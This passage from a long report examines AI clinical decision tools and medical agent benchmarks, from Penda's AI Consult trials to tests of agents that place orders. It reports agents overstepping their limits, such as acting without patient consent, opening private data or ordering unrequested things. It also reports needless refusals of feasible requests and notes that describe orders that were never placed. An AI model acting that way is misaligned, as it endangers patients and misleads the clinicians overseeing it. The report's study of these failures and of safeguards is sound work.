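- Red is a pop-up for safety-critical problems, such as missing vital signs. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but does not have to change anything.

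AI Consult is at level 2 on the scale of autonomy. Unusually, the clinician decides first and the model comments afterwards. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest that she says she would have missed on any other day, and who credits AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. It also ran the model for the other half but hid the alerts, so that the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received. The comparison covers 39,579 visits, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 39,849, which is not the sum of the two groups.) A panel of 108 doctors then rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which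 clinicians had the tool.

The table shows results for March and April, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the relative and absolute reductions in the paper.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
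| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the reduction in the last row would mean about 29,000 fewer visits with a treatment error. The doctors who rated the visits judged that half of those with AI Consult still had one. But when two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

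The raters also saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes than those without it (about 600 characters versus 490), partly because the alerts flagged missing information. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better documentation rather than better care, especially in history-taking, where a clinician can ask a question without writing down the answer.

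### Results for patients

Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Such calls are a poor way to detect errors. Patients whose prescriptions the raters considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients with appropriate prescriptions (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

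A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patients' outcomes more carefully. It enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, but OpenAI had given Penda computing credits to develop the tool, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

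Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Pipeline, contributed 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group.

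The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so a benefit of that size is unlikely. Its results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. A panel of Kenyan family doctors did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group as better. The tool probably improves decisions somewhat, but most primary care patients recover whether or not the decision was ideal, so a modest improvement is hard to detect in their outcomes.

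### How clinicians responded to red alerts

Korom and colleagues tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the model's last signal on at least one part of the visit was red. In the first weeks this happened in 35–40% of visits in both groups, so showing the alerts to clinicians had made almost no difference. This was partly because the software was slow and did not display the alerts reliably.

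Penda made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians how their own rate compared with others'. The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, to 12.7%. By the end, about 35% of visits in the AI group started with a red alert and 20% finished with one, so clinicians were resolving somewhat less than half of the problems. This estimate is approximate because a new alert can appear late in a visit.

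Ignoring an alert can have serious consequences. During the first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

In the randomised trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice and the clinician's response separately.

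| The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Clinician's response justified | 28.4% |

Much of the model's advice at Penda was sound, but clinicians followed little of it in full, so the main problem there seems to have been too little reliance on the model. But red alerts cover only the cases in which the model objected. In the earlier study, raters found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the model's final signal on treatment was green, and a wrong or incomplete diagnosis in 20.5% of visits where its final signal on diagnosis was green. A clinician who treats a green signal as an all-clear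 will miss these errors. In one reported case, a patient in the first three months of pregnancy received a medicine that is unsafe at that stage, and the model did not suggest an alternative.

An earlier version of AI Consult gave several paragraphs of advice when a clinician clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians used this version. Some of the model's mistakes involved local shorthand or conditions. It interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

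The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and all or part of it appeared in the clinician's final notes in 67 of them (58%). Clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Much of the gap between these rates may come from how the reviewers counted. The researchers audited the 37 cases rated as major and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The wrong treatment then stayed in the notes and counted as adopted advice, even though the model had not changed the clinician's decision. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm.

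### Planted errors in Pakistan

Researchers at Penda could not isolate the effect of the model's mistakes because they could not control when it made them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced the mistakes. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources, or both.

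The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT. The other 22 received the same kind of recommendations, but with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| Average score | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
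| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The second row includes partial credit, so it is not quite the share of correct diagnoses. According to the trial record on MedPath, a doctor earned 18 points for the best diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one.

These averages also understate the effect of a planted error. Both groups had sound advice on three cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole difference comes from the other three, where the gap would be about 28 points in diagnostic reasoning. The advice was also optional, and only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal that summarises research.

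The trial shows that a model's mistakes can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It cannot show how often this would harm patients, because the model was wrong in half of the cases, far more often than the experts found in Penda's red alerts. In a written case, the facts have also already been selected, and the doctor cannot examine the patient, order a test or wait a day. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study of live voice support, notes that most randomised evidence in this field comes from written cases or similarly structured tasks. In a real clinic, the doctor would have more chances to notice the mistake, but also more interruptions.

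The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether faulty advice is worse than none. Other experiments suggest it is. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect advice made participants less accurate than professionals working alone.

Experience helps clinicians catch a model's errors, but even very experienced clinicians often miss them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced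 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Clinicians also accept machine errors outside experiments. The article *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Clinicians miss some of the model's errors because they defer to advice in general. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, researchers gave doctors accurate or inaccurate advice about X-rays and labelled it as coming from an AI or a human. The doctors were susceptible to inaccurate advice under both labels. The researchers note, however, that a doctor usually looks at the case before asking a colleague, and can then discuss it with them.

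### How wording and order change decisions

A language model can also mislead without stating anything false. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people with self-reported medical training to answer questions from the US medical licensing exam. Participants then read a model's analysis and could revise their answers.

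The models helped overall, raising participants' accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. But participants changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 2.81% of trials, on average across the models. Participants who had started with the correct answer did this 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% of the time even when it was right. In one case, the patient had earwax but heard well. The model's analysis focused on possible undiagnosed hearing loss, and the participant abandoned a correct answer for fear of missing it.

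The experiment is better evidence that such reversals happen than that wording causes them, because participants may have misread a good explanation and gave their reasons after seeing the correct answer. The researchers also tested wording separately by holding the information constant and varying the language, but in that part language models made the decisions, not people. Still, a developer who checks only whether each statement is true would miss the problem. For a patient on lisinopril, "the potassium is slightly above range but stable" and "the potassium is high" could describe the same result and lead to different decisions.

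Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports experiments in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Doctors did too, particularly when the model gave its explanation before they had formed a view. This is consistent with the trial mentioned earlier, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. That result was an average over all cases, and deferring to the model helps whenever it is right.

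### Better on average, worse when the model is wrong

An invented example shows how the Kenyan and Pakistani results fit together. Suppose doctors working alone make the wrong decision for 200 of 1,000 patients (20%). When a model gives them correct advice, they are wrong 10% of the time. When it gives them wrong advice, they either catch the error and decide correctly, or follow it.

If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases and doctors catch a share *c* of its errors, the number of wrong decisions is 1,000 × [0.1 × (1 − *e*) + *e* × (1 − *c*)].

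| Invented example: wrong decisions per 1,000 (200 without AI) | Doctors catch 80% of errors | Doctors catch 50% | Doctors catch 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model wrong in 5% of cases | 105 | 120 | 135 |
| Model wrong in 10% of cases | 110 | 140 | 170 |
| Model wrong in 20% of cases | 120 | 180 | 240 |

In the middle cell, using the tool reduces wrong decisions from 180 to 90 among the 900 patients for whom the model is right, and increases them from 20 to 50 among the 100 for whom it is wrong. The total falls from 200 to 140, so a study of average care would favour the tool, but an experiment limited to the 100 would show harm. At the 50% error rate in the Pakistani trial, doctors who caught half of the errors would make 300 wrong decisions, so that trial cannot settle whether a tool is worth using.

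The model's error rate probably affects how often doctors catch its errors. AHRQ, the US agency for research on the quality of health care, warns that people monitor an automated system less closely when it is highly reliable, and so miss the few errors it makes. Suppose that a new version of the model halves its error rate from 10% to 5%, but doctors grow complacent and catch 20% of errors instead of 80%. Wrong decisions would rise from 110 to 135.

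In the example's middle cell, the model alone would have made 100 wrong decisions. Doctors using it made 140, because they also rejected good advice for 90 patients. Penda's clinicians similarly left valid alerts unresolved. This is a reason not to assume that a human reviewer always adds safety. But the argument depends on all errors being equally harmful, and a doctor who catches only half of the model's errors may still catch the most dangerous ones. It also requires somebody to know the model's error rate for the patients in question.

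### Loss of skill

Clinicians can catch errors only if they could have made the decision themselves, so a decline in their skills would gradually weaken every safeguard that relies on them. The best-known evidence, which Agweyu and colleagues cite in their trial report, comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight polyps. In procedures done without the AI, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. The finding also may not apply to reasoning about symptoms, which is a different skill from recognising a shape on a screen.

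There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians catch language models' errors. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* finds that warnings about premature acceptance of a model's answers come from viewpoints and surveys. Trainees may be most at risk, because they could never acquire a skill. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that the medical students with the weakest diagnostic accuracy benefited most from AI, but that students did not seem able to tell whether it was helping or misleading them.

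Among Penda clinicians with the tool, however, the share of visits in which the model's first signal on at least one part of the visit was red fell from 45% to 35%. It hardly changed among those without the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, since clinicians were avoiding mistakes before any alert appeared. That is plausible, because the tool gives feedback on decisions clinicians have already attempted, as a teacher would. But the measure relies on the model's own ratings, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the model rates well. Penda could test whether the improvement lasts by switching off the alerts for a few weeks while the model keeps running in the background.

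### What makes review effective

Clinicians need time to review the model's output. In the first Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, and the extra time was concentrated in visits with many alerts. That difference would add more than an hour and a half to the day of a clinician who sees 30 patients. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, possibly because nobody was pressing clinicians to act on the alerts.

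Having time to review advice helps little if the reviewer cannot check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and that the AI's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. For example, a doctor who approves a lisinopril renewal needs to see the potassium result itself.

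The evidence on the order of judgements supports the remedy suggested earlier for AMIE's review screen, in which doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's. AI Consult already works this way. For a routine renewal, the extra step could be small. The doctor would check the blood pressure and potassium, choose to renew, change or stop the drug, and only then see the software's suggestion. If the suggestion matched the doctor's choice, the renewal would go out at once, and the doctor would spend more time only on cases where they differed.

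A warning attached to doubtful advice may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method is promising, but it depends on the other models detecting the error, which may be harder when all the models share the same gap in knowledge than when a researcher has planted the error.

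Reviewers also need the authority to reject the model's advice. Penda's clinicians were allowed to overrule any alert, but managers ranked them by how many alerts they left in red. The ranking made the tool more effective because most alerts were sound, but it also rewarded clinicians for agreeing with the model even when it was wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. A fairer measure would exclude alerts that the clinician had good reason to reject. Doctors may also defer to the software if they expect more legal trouble for overruling it than for following it.

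The timing of the review also affects authority. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the alerts earlier.

Finally, a clinic has to measure how often clinicians disagree with the model and find out who was right. The agreement rate in Utah may partly reflect automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. The panel in the Kenyan trial avoided this problem by judging the model's advice and the clinician's response separately, but it would have needed a sample of green signals to find the errors that neither the model nor the clinician noticed.

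To estimate within 10 percentage points what share of the model's errors doctors catch, a study needs about 100 errors. If the model is wrong in 4% of cases, a panel would have to examine about 2,500 cases to find that many. A clinic could get an answer sooner by planting errors in its own review queue, as Qazi's team did in its trials. It would have to stop the fake cases before they reached a pharmacy and tell doctors that the queue contained some, which might keep them alert.

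## Tests of models that choose or place medical orders

The number of errors clinicians have to catch depends on how often a model chooses wrongly. Researchers can measure this error rate without risk to patients by letting models choose tests, drugs and referrals in simulated records or written cases, then working out what would have happened if each choice had taken effect.

### Placing orders in a simulated record

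*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital record system with de-identified data from 100 Stanford patients. Two doctors wrote 300 tasks for agents to do in it. An agent can use nine functions, such as searching for laboratory results or creating a medication order, and has eight rounds to finish a task. The example below shows one type of task, with a made-up potassium level.

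1. A doctor tells the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and order a supplement if it is too low. The hospital supplies the drug's code and a dosing rule: 10 units for every 0.1 below a level of 3.5.
2. The agent sends a request to read the result, and the system returns 3.2.
3. The agent works out that 3.2 is three steps below the threshold, so the dose is 30 units.
4. The agent sends a request to write the order, with the patient's number, the drug code and the dose.
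5. The system replies that the order succeeded, but does not save it. A grading program then checks what the agent sent.

The doctor has already decided what to do at each potassium level, as with the insulin rule in UpDoc, so the task tests an agent's ability to carry out a decision more than its ability to make one. A doctor might want a smaller dose of potassium for a patient on lisinopril, which raises potassium. The rule does not mention other drugs, so an agent can pass without checking for them.

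Half of the 300 tasks only require the agent to read the record, and the other half require it to write something, such as a blood pressure reading, a referral or an order. These were the results in early 2025 for four of the 12 models tested.

| Model | All tasks | Reading | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.7% | 85.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0% | 52.7% | 71.3% |
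| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.3% | 34.0% | 42.7% |

Nine of the 12 models did better at reading than at writing. But many failures were errors in the format of the output. Gemini 2.0 Flash sent an invalid request in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped the request in extra formatting, and other models failed because they answered in a full sentence when the grader accepted only a number. A model's failure rate is therefore not the rate at which it would have harmed patients.

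A high score on the benchmark is not good evidence of safe prescribing. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, points out that only three of the original tasks require a medication order, presumably because few patients had levels low enough to need one. Ghafouri also deleted the lookup from 38 correct runs in which the agent had checked a laboratory result before placing an order. The benchmark's grader still passed all 38, so an agent that orders 30 units of potassium without checking the patient's level can pass if the dose happens to be right.

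The latest scores come from the same paper, published in November 2026. On the original tasks and 15 extra medication tasks, gpt-oss 120B passed 48% of its runs and Qwen3 32B passed 45%. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and are much less capable than the leading commercial models, so these scores do not show that models have become worse since 2025. A second version of the benchmark has a better prompt, tools for arithmetic, and a memory that adds instructions after each failure, according to *Medmarks* (2026). The memory should raise an agent's score, but a hospital would not want the agent to learn by making mistakes with patients.

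### Longer tasks and unrequested actions

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), the main successor, has longer and more realistic tasks. It adapts 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. An agent needs an average of 27 steps to find the relevant data, make a decision, place the orders and write a note. The system saves the orders, so graders can check the record afterwards.

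The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt but completed only 28% in all three of its attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, released a month earlier, completed 28% on a single attempt. Newer versions were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 29%, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, so the leading models probably do better now.

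About half of the failed checks involved clinical reasoning. In a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the model had the right general plan but left out a dose, a follow-up test or a safety warning. When an order was missing, the model had usually described the correct order in its note but never placed it. A doctor who read such a note would think a blood test, for example, had already been arranged.

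Neither MedAgentBench nor PhysicianBench counts orders that nobody requested. MedAgentBench fails an agent that orders potassium for a patient with a normal level, but it reports only whether the agent passed. PhysicianBench checks that the expected orders are in the record, so an agent that also ordered an unnecessary scan might still pass.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) also tested for unauthorised actions, but in patient advocacy, the administrative work of getting a patient care that a clinician has recommended, such as a new walker. It ran 14 models on 47 simulated cases, with software checking every action as the agent took it. The agent achieved everything the case required in 921 of 1,974 runs, but it broke a rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). The most common violation was acting without a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached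 the required outcomes in 82% of its runs but did so without breaking a rule in only 53%.

The researchers then took a route they had already verified and gave it to two models. The share of runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 92% for one model and from 44% to 97% for the other. Part of the gain came from runs that would otherwise have failed to reach the outcome. Still, the result somewhat supports having people plan the steps in advance.

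Two benchmarks outside medicine measure overreach more directly. *OverAct* (2026) compares the tools an agent uses with the minimum that the request needs. In tests of seven models, unnecessary access to private data was widespread, and the results broadly fitted a prediction that such access increases as requests become vaguer. By that logic, "sort out this patient's blood pressure" is riskier than "prepare a renewal of lisinopril 10 mg". *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) leaves the forbidden action technically possible, because blocking it would make it impossible to test whether the agent holds back on its own.

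*Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), the closest medical equivalent, examined whether medical agents open patient identifiers that they do not need. It concluded that an agent may have opened such data even when its answer contains none of it. Hospitals still have no published figure for how often a given model orders a drug or scan that nobody asked for.

### Harm from acting and from holding back

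A model can also harm a patient by recommending too little. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured both kinds of harm with 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They listed 4,249 things that a doctor might plausibly do in these cases, and three doctors rated each one from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it that way.

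In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an error of commission by advising that she get the dose more slowly, with other drugs beforehand to prevent a reaction.

Omissions were much more common. The first version of the paper reported potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and later papers still cite that figure. A 2026 revision replaced it with results for 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering.

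| Result in the 2026 revision | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Cases with potential for severe harm, best to worst system | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Share of severe errors that were omissions | More than 80% |
| Cases with potential for severe harm if the model recommends nothing | 37% |

The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. The researchers also created 1,000 variants of the cases, with changes that should not affect the right answer, and every model did worse on them.

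The 37% figure is a strong objection to a simple rule of restraint. A model that never recommends anything cannot suggest a dangerous drug, but by this measure it would do worse than every system tested. *IatroBench* (2026) similarly found that, in all six models it tested, the average score for harm from omissions was higher than for harm from wrong actions.

The NOHARM figures probably overstate the harm from omissions, though. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the model implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. The 37% also applies only if nobody else acts, but when a model hands the case to a doctor, the doctor can still treat the patient.

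Omissions are also a better argument for complete advice than for more autonomy, because a model that fails to recommend a potassium test will not order one when allowed to place orders by itself. Caution alone does not explain omissions. In *IatroBench*, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score for omissions and almost the highest for wrong actions, and in NOHARM omissions made up a larger share of the severe errors of weaker models. A more capable model could therefore leave out less without having any more power to act.

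The case for autonomy is stronger when the doctor leaves something out. In a randomised study in the revised NOHARM paper, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out good suggestions from the model, as Penda's clinicians did with its alerts. A level 4 model would have carried out both those suggestions and its bad ones.

### When the right step is to ask first

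*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) found the opposite problem in cancer treatment. The study tested nine models on 2,005 decisions, 1,586 from US cancer guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. A fixed program scored the answers, and two oncologists who checked a sample agreed with it 93% of the time.

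Suppose a patient has colorectal cancer that has spread, and the record does not state whether the tumour has certain mutations. The guideline requires doctors to know this before they choose one class of drug, so the correct answer is to ask for a genetic test. A model that names a drug anyway has made an unsafe commitment.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 37% of the guideline decisions right. On 36% of the guideline decisions and 66% of the case reports, no model was correct. The case-report figure is weak evidence of error, because the "correct" treatment was whatever the doctor in the report had given, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. The guideline figure is more reliable, because when two other oncologists audited 80 of the decisions that every model had failed, both thought the official answer was wrong in only two.

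Seven of the nine models committed too early in 4–8% of the guideline decisions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in about 21%, although neither scored higher overall. The paper plausibly attributes this to tuning for decisiveness, but the researchers did not study how the companies trained the models.

The mix of questions also favours caution. According to the paper, about 84% of the guideline decisions call for more information first, so a model that always asked for more would usually choose the right kind of action. However, the paper also describes 920 of those decisions as choices between permitted treatments, which is not entirely consistent with the 84% figure.

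NOHARM mostly penalises models for leaving things out, while the cancer study penalises them for choosing treatment too early. The two are compatible. In the colorectal case, the right answer is to order the genetic test and wait for the result before choosing the drug, so a model can err by omitting the test or by naming a drug too soon. A sensible rule would therefore restrict treatment more than gathering information, although needless tests can also do harm. Waiting can do harm too, for example if a patient's lisinopril runs out next week and the potassium test is overdue. A doctor might order the test and prescribe a few weeks' supply in the meantime.

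Newer models did not reliably do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 16% of the guideline decisions right, compared with 23% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It committed too early 331 times, compared with 104 for the older model, and stopped to request evidence 4 times, compared with 155. GLM-5.1 was not clearly better than GLM-5. All nine models date from April 2026 or earlier, so later ones could change the result. GPT-5.5, which completed the most tasks in PhysicianBench, was also one of the two quickest to commit in this test, so a hospital that chooses a model by how many tasks it completes may get one that is too ready to act.

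*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, July 2026) concludes that language models are not yet safe for autonomous clinical decision support. It argues from existing studies rather than reporting a new experiment, and it mainly concerns patients who report symptoms directly to an AI. Eight of its 13 authors are affiliated with the company Atman Labs.

The paper mainly argues that models do not take enough account of what a patient has not mentioned. It cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases. When researchers cut the history to 20% of its information, the figure rose only to 13.8%. The paper also objects that successful trials tend to exclude difficult patients. For example, one evaluation of software that conducts primary care visits by itself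 reported 96.3% agreement with clinicians on the main diagnosis, but only for cases that passed a confidence threshold; agreement was 87.0% for the rest.

Sivanathan and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which rewards probable and agreeable text and does not reflect the harm of missing a dangerous disease. This explanation is less convincing than their evidence, because the cancer study used similar models and most of them asked for more information far more readily than GPT-5.5 did. Their proposal for better tests is useful even if the explanation is wrong. Researchers would deliberately leave facts out of a case and penalise needless escalation as well as missed emergencies. Needless escalation matters in practice, since Doctronic's software escalated 28% of requests and doctors thought almost a third of those escalations were unnecessary.

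### Autonomy in hospitals today

Hospitals give their agents much less freedom than these tests do. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* reports interviews with 20 people in the United States, including developers, researchers and clinicians, conducted between August and December 2025. One participant described current systems as "0% autonomous", with a physician always in the loop.

Participants reported the most success with documentation, billing, scheduling and requests for insurers' approval, where a mistake is less likely to injure anyone. The clinical example closest to placing an order was an assistant that helps program deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses to the brain. It cuts the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five, but it is at level 3 because the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Even simple orders can be hard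 to automate. One participant pointed out that getting a patient a wheelchair involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms, and an agent that only fills in a form leaves most of that work undone.

The 20 people interviewed, some of them recruited through other participants, cannot represent every American hospital. The paper's claim that no fully autonomous AI exists in clinical settings is too broad, since IDx-DR already screens for eye disease at level 5 autonomy. The interviews also ended before Utah's pilot began. They are better evidence about language-model agents inside hospitals, where doctors remain liable and have good reason to insist on signing off.

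### An agent that can draft but not sign

A hospital that wants to keep an agent at level 3 can build the limit into its record system. An instruction such as "do not sign orders" is a weak safeguard because the model may not follow it. Suppose the agent prepares renewals of lisinopril 10 mg for a doctor to sign. The limits below address the three causes of excessive agency that OWASP lists: unneeded functions, broad permissions and missing checks.

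| Limit | What the record system enforces |
| --- | --- |
| One patient | The agent's access covers only the patient who asked, and expires when the task ends |
| Relevant data | The agent can read medicines, blood pressure, potassium results and pregnancy status, but not the whole record |
| Drafts only | The agent has no function for signing, and its account cannot turn a draft into an active prescription |
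| Fixed contents | The system rejects any drug other than lisinopril, any dose other than 10 mg, and any supply longer than 90 days |
| Required test | The system looks up the potassium result itself, and blocks the draft if the result is high or too old |
| Signature | The doctor signs one exact draft, and any later change cancels the signature |

The fourth and fifth limits do not depend on the model reporting truthfully or calculating correctly. If the agent writes 100 mg, the system rejects the draft. If the agent skips the potassium test, as in Ghafouri's altered runs, the system still detects the omission.

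*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for an agent that runs laboratory experiments. When agent execution is switched off, the agent can fill in the form for injecting a sample into an instrument, but a person has to submit it. The agent cannot delete records or alter the history of its own actions. There is also a stop button, but it cannot interrupt an injection that has already started. A hospital's stop button could likewise block a draft order but could not recall tablets that a patient has already collected.

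The hospital also has to decide how often to interrupt the doctor. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) warns that people may pay less attention to permission requests as they become more frequent. If the agent asked before opening each laboratory result, the doctor might start approving requests automatically, including the one for the prescription. It would be better for the hospital to decide in advance what the agent can read, so that the agent asks the doctor only to sign the prescription. The signing screen should show the drug, the dose and the latest potassium result with its date, without recommending approval.

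A second model could also check the drafts, but it needs to see more than the final answer. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in agents' runs and asked six models to find them. When the models saw only the final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of correct runs and could not identify errors that left the answer unchanged. They did much better when they also saw the agent's requests and the record system's replies. A majority vote of the six, combined with a program that applied fixed rules, caught 97% of the errors. But if only 1% of orders contained an error, three out of four warnings from the best single model would be false alarms. MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, which a simple dose limit would have stopped.

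Strict limits can also cause omissions. If the patient mentions dizziness, the agent is not allowed to draft a lower dose, and if it can only draft renewals, it might ignore the symptom. It therefore needs a way to message the doctor at any time, for example to report that the patient feels dizzy and has had no potassium test for 14 months. It also needs an accurate description of what it is allowed to do. In *What the LLM Should Not Say*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that giving an assistant a detailed description of their brain-recording software reduced its refusals of feasible requests from 27.8% to 8.3%. The researchers work for the company that makes the software, and the test had only 36 questions, but it is sensible to measure needless refusals as well as overreach.

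Because drafts can influence clinicians, *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends measuring how they change final decisions and how much work it takes to review them. The hospital should also log every attempt that the record system blocks, such as an agent trying to draft 20 mg of lisinopril. Blocked attempts don't harm the patient, but the hospital can use the log to measure how often its agent goes beyond the task.

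## Triage advice from ChatGPT Health

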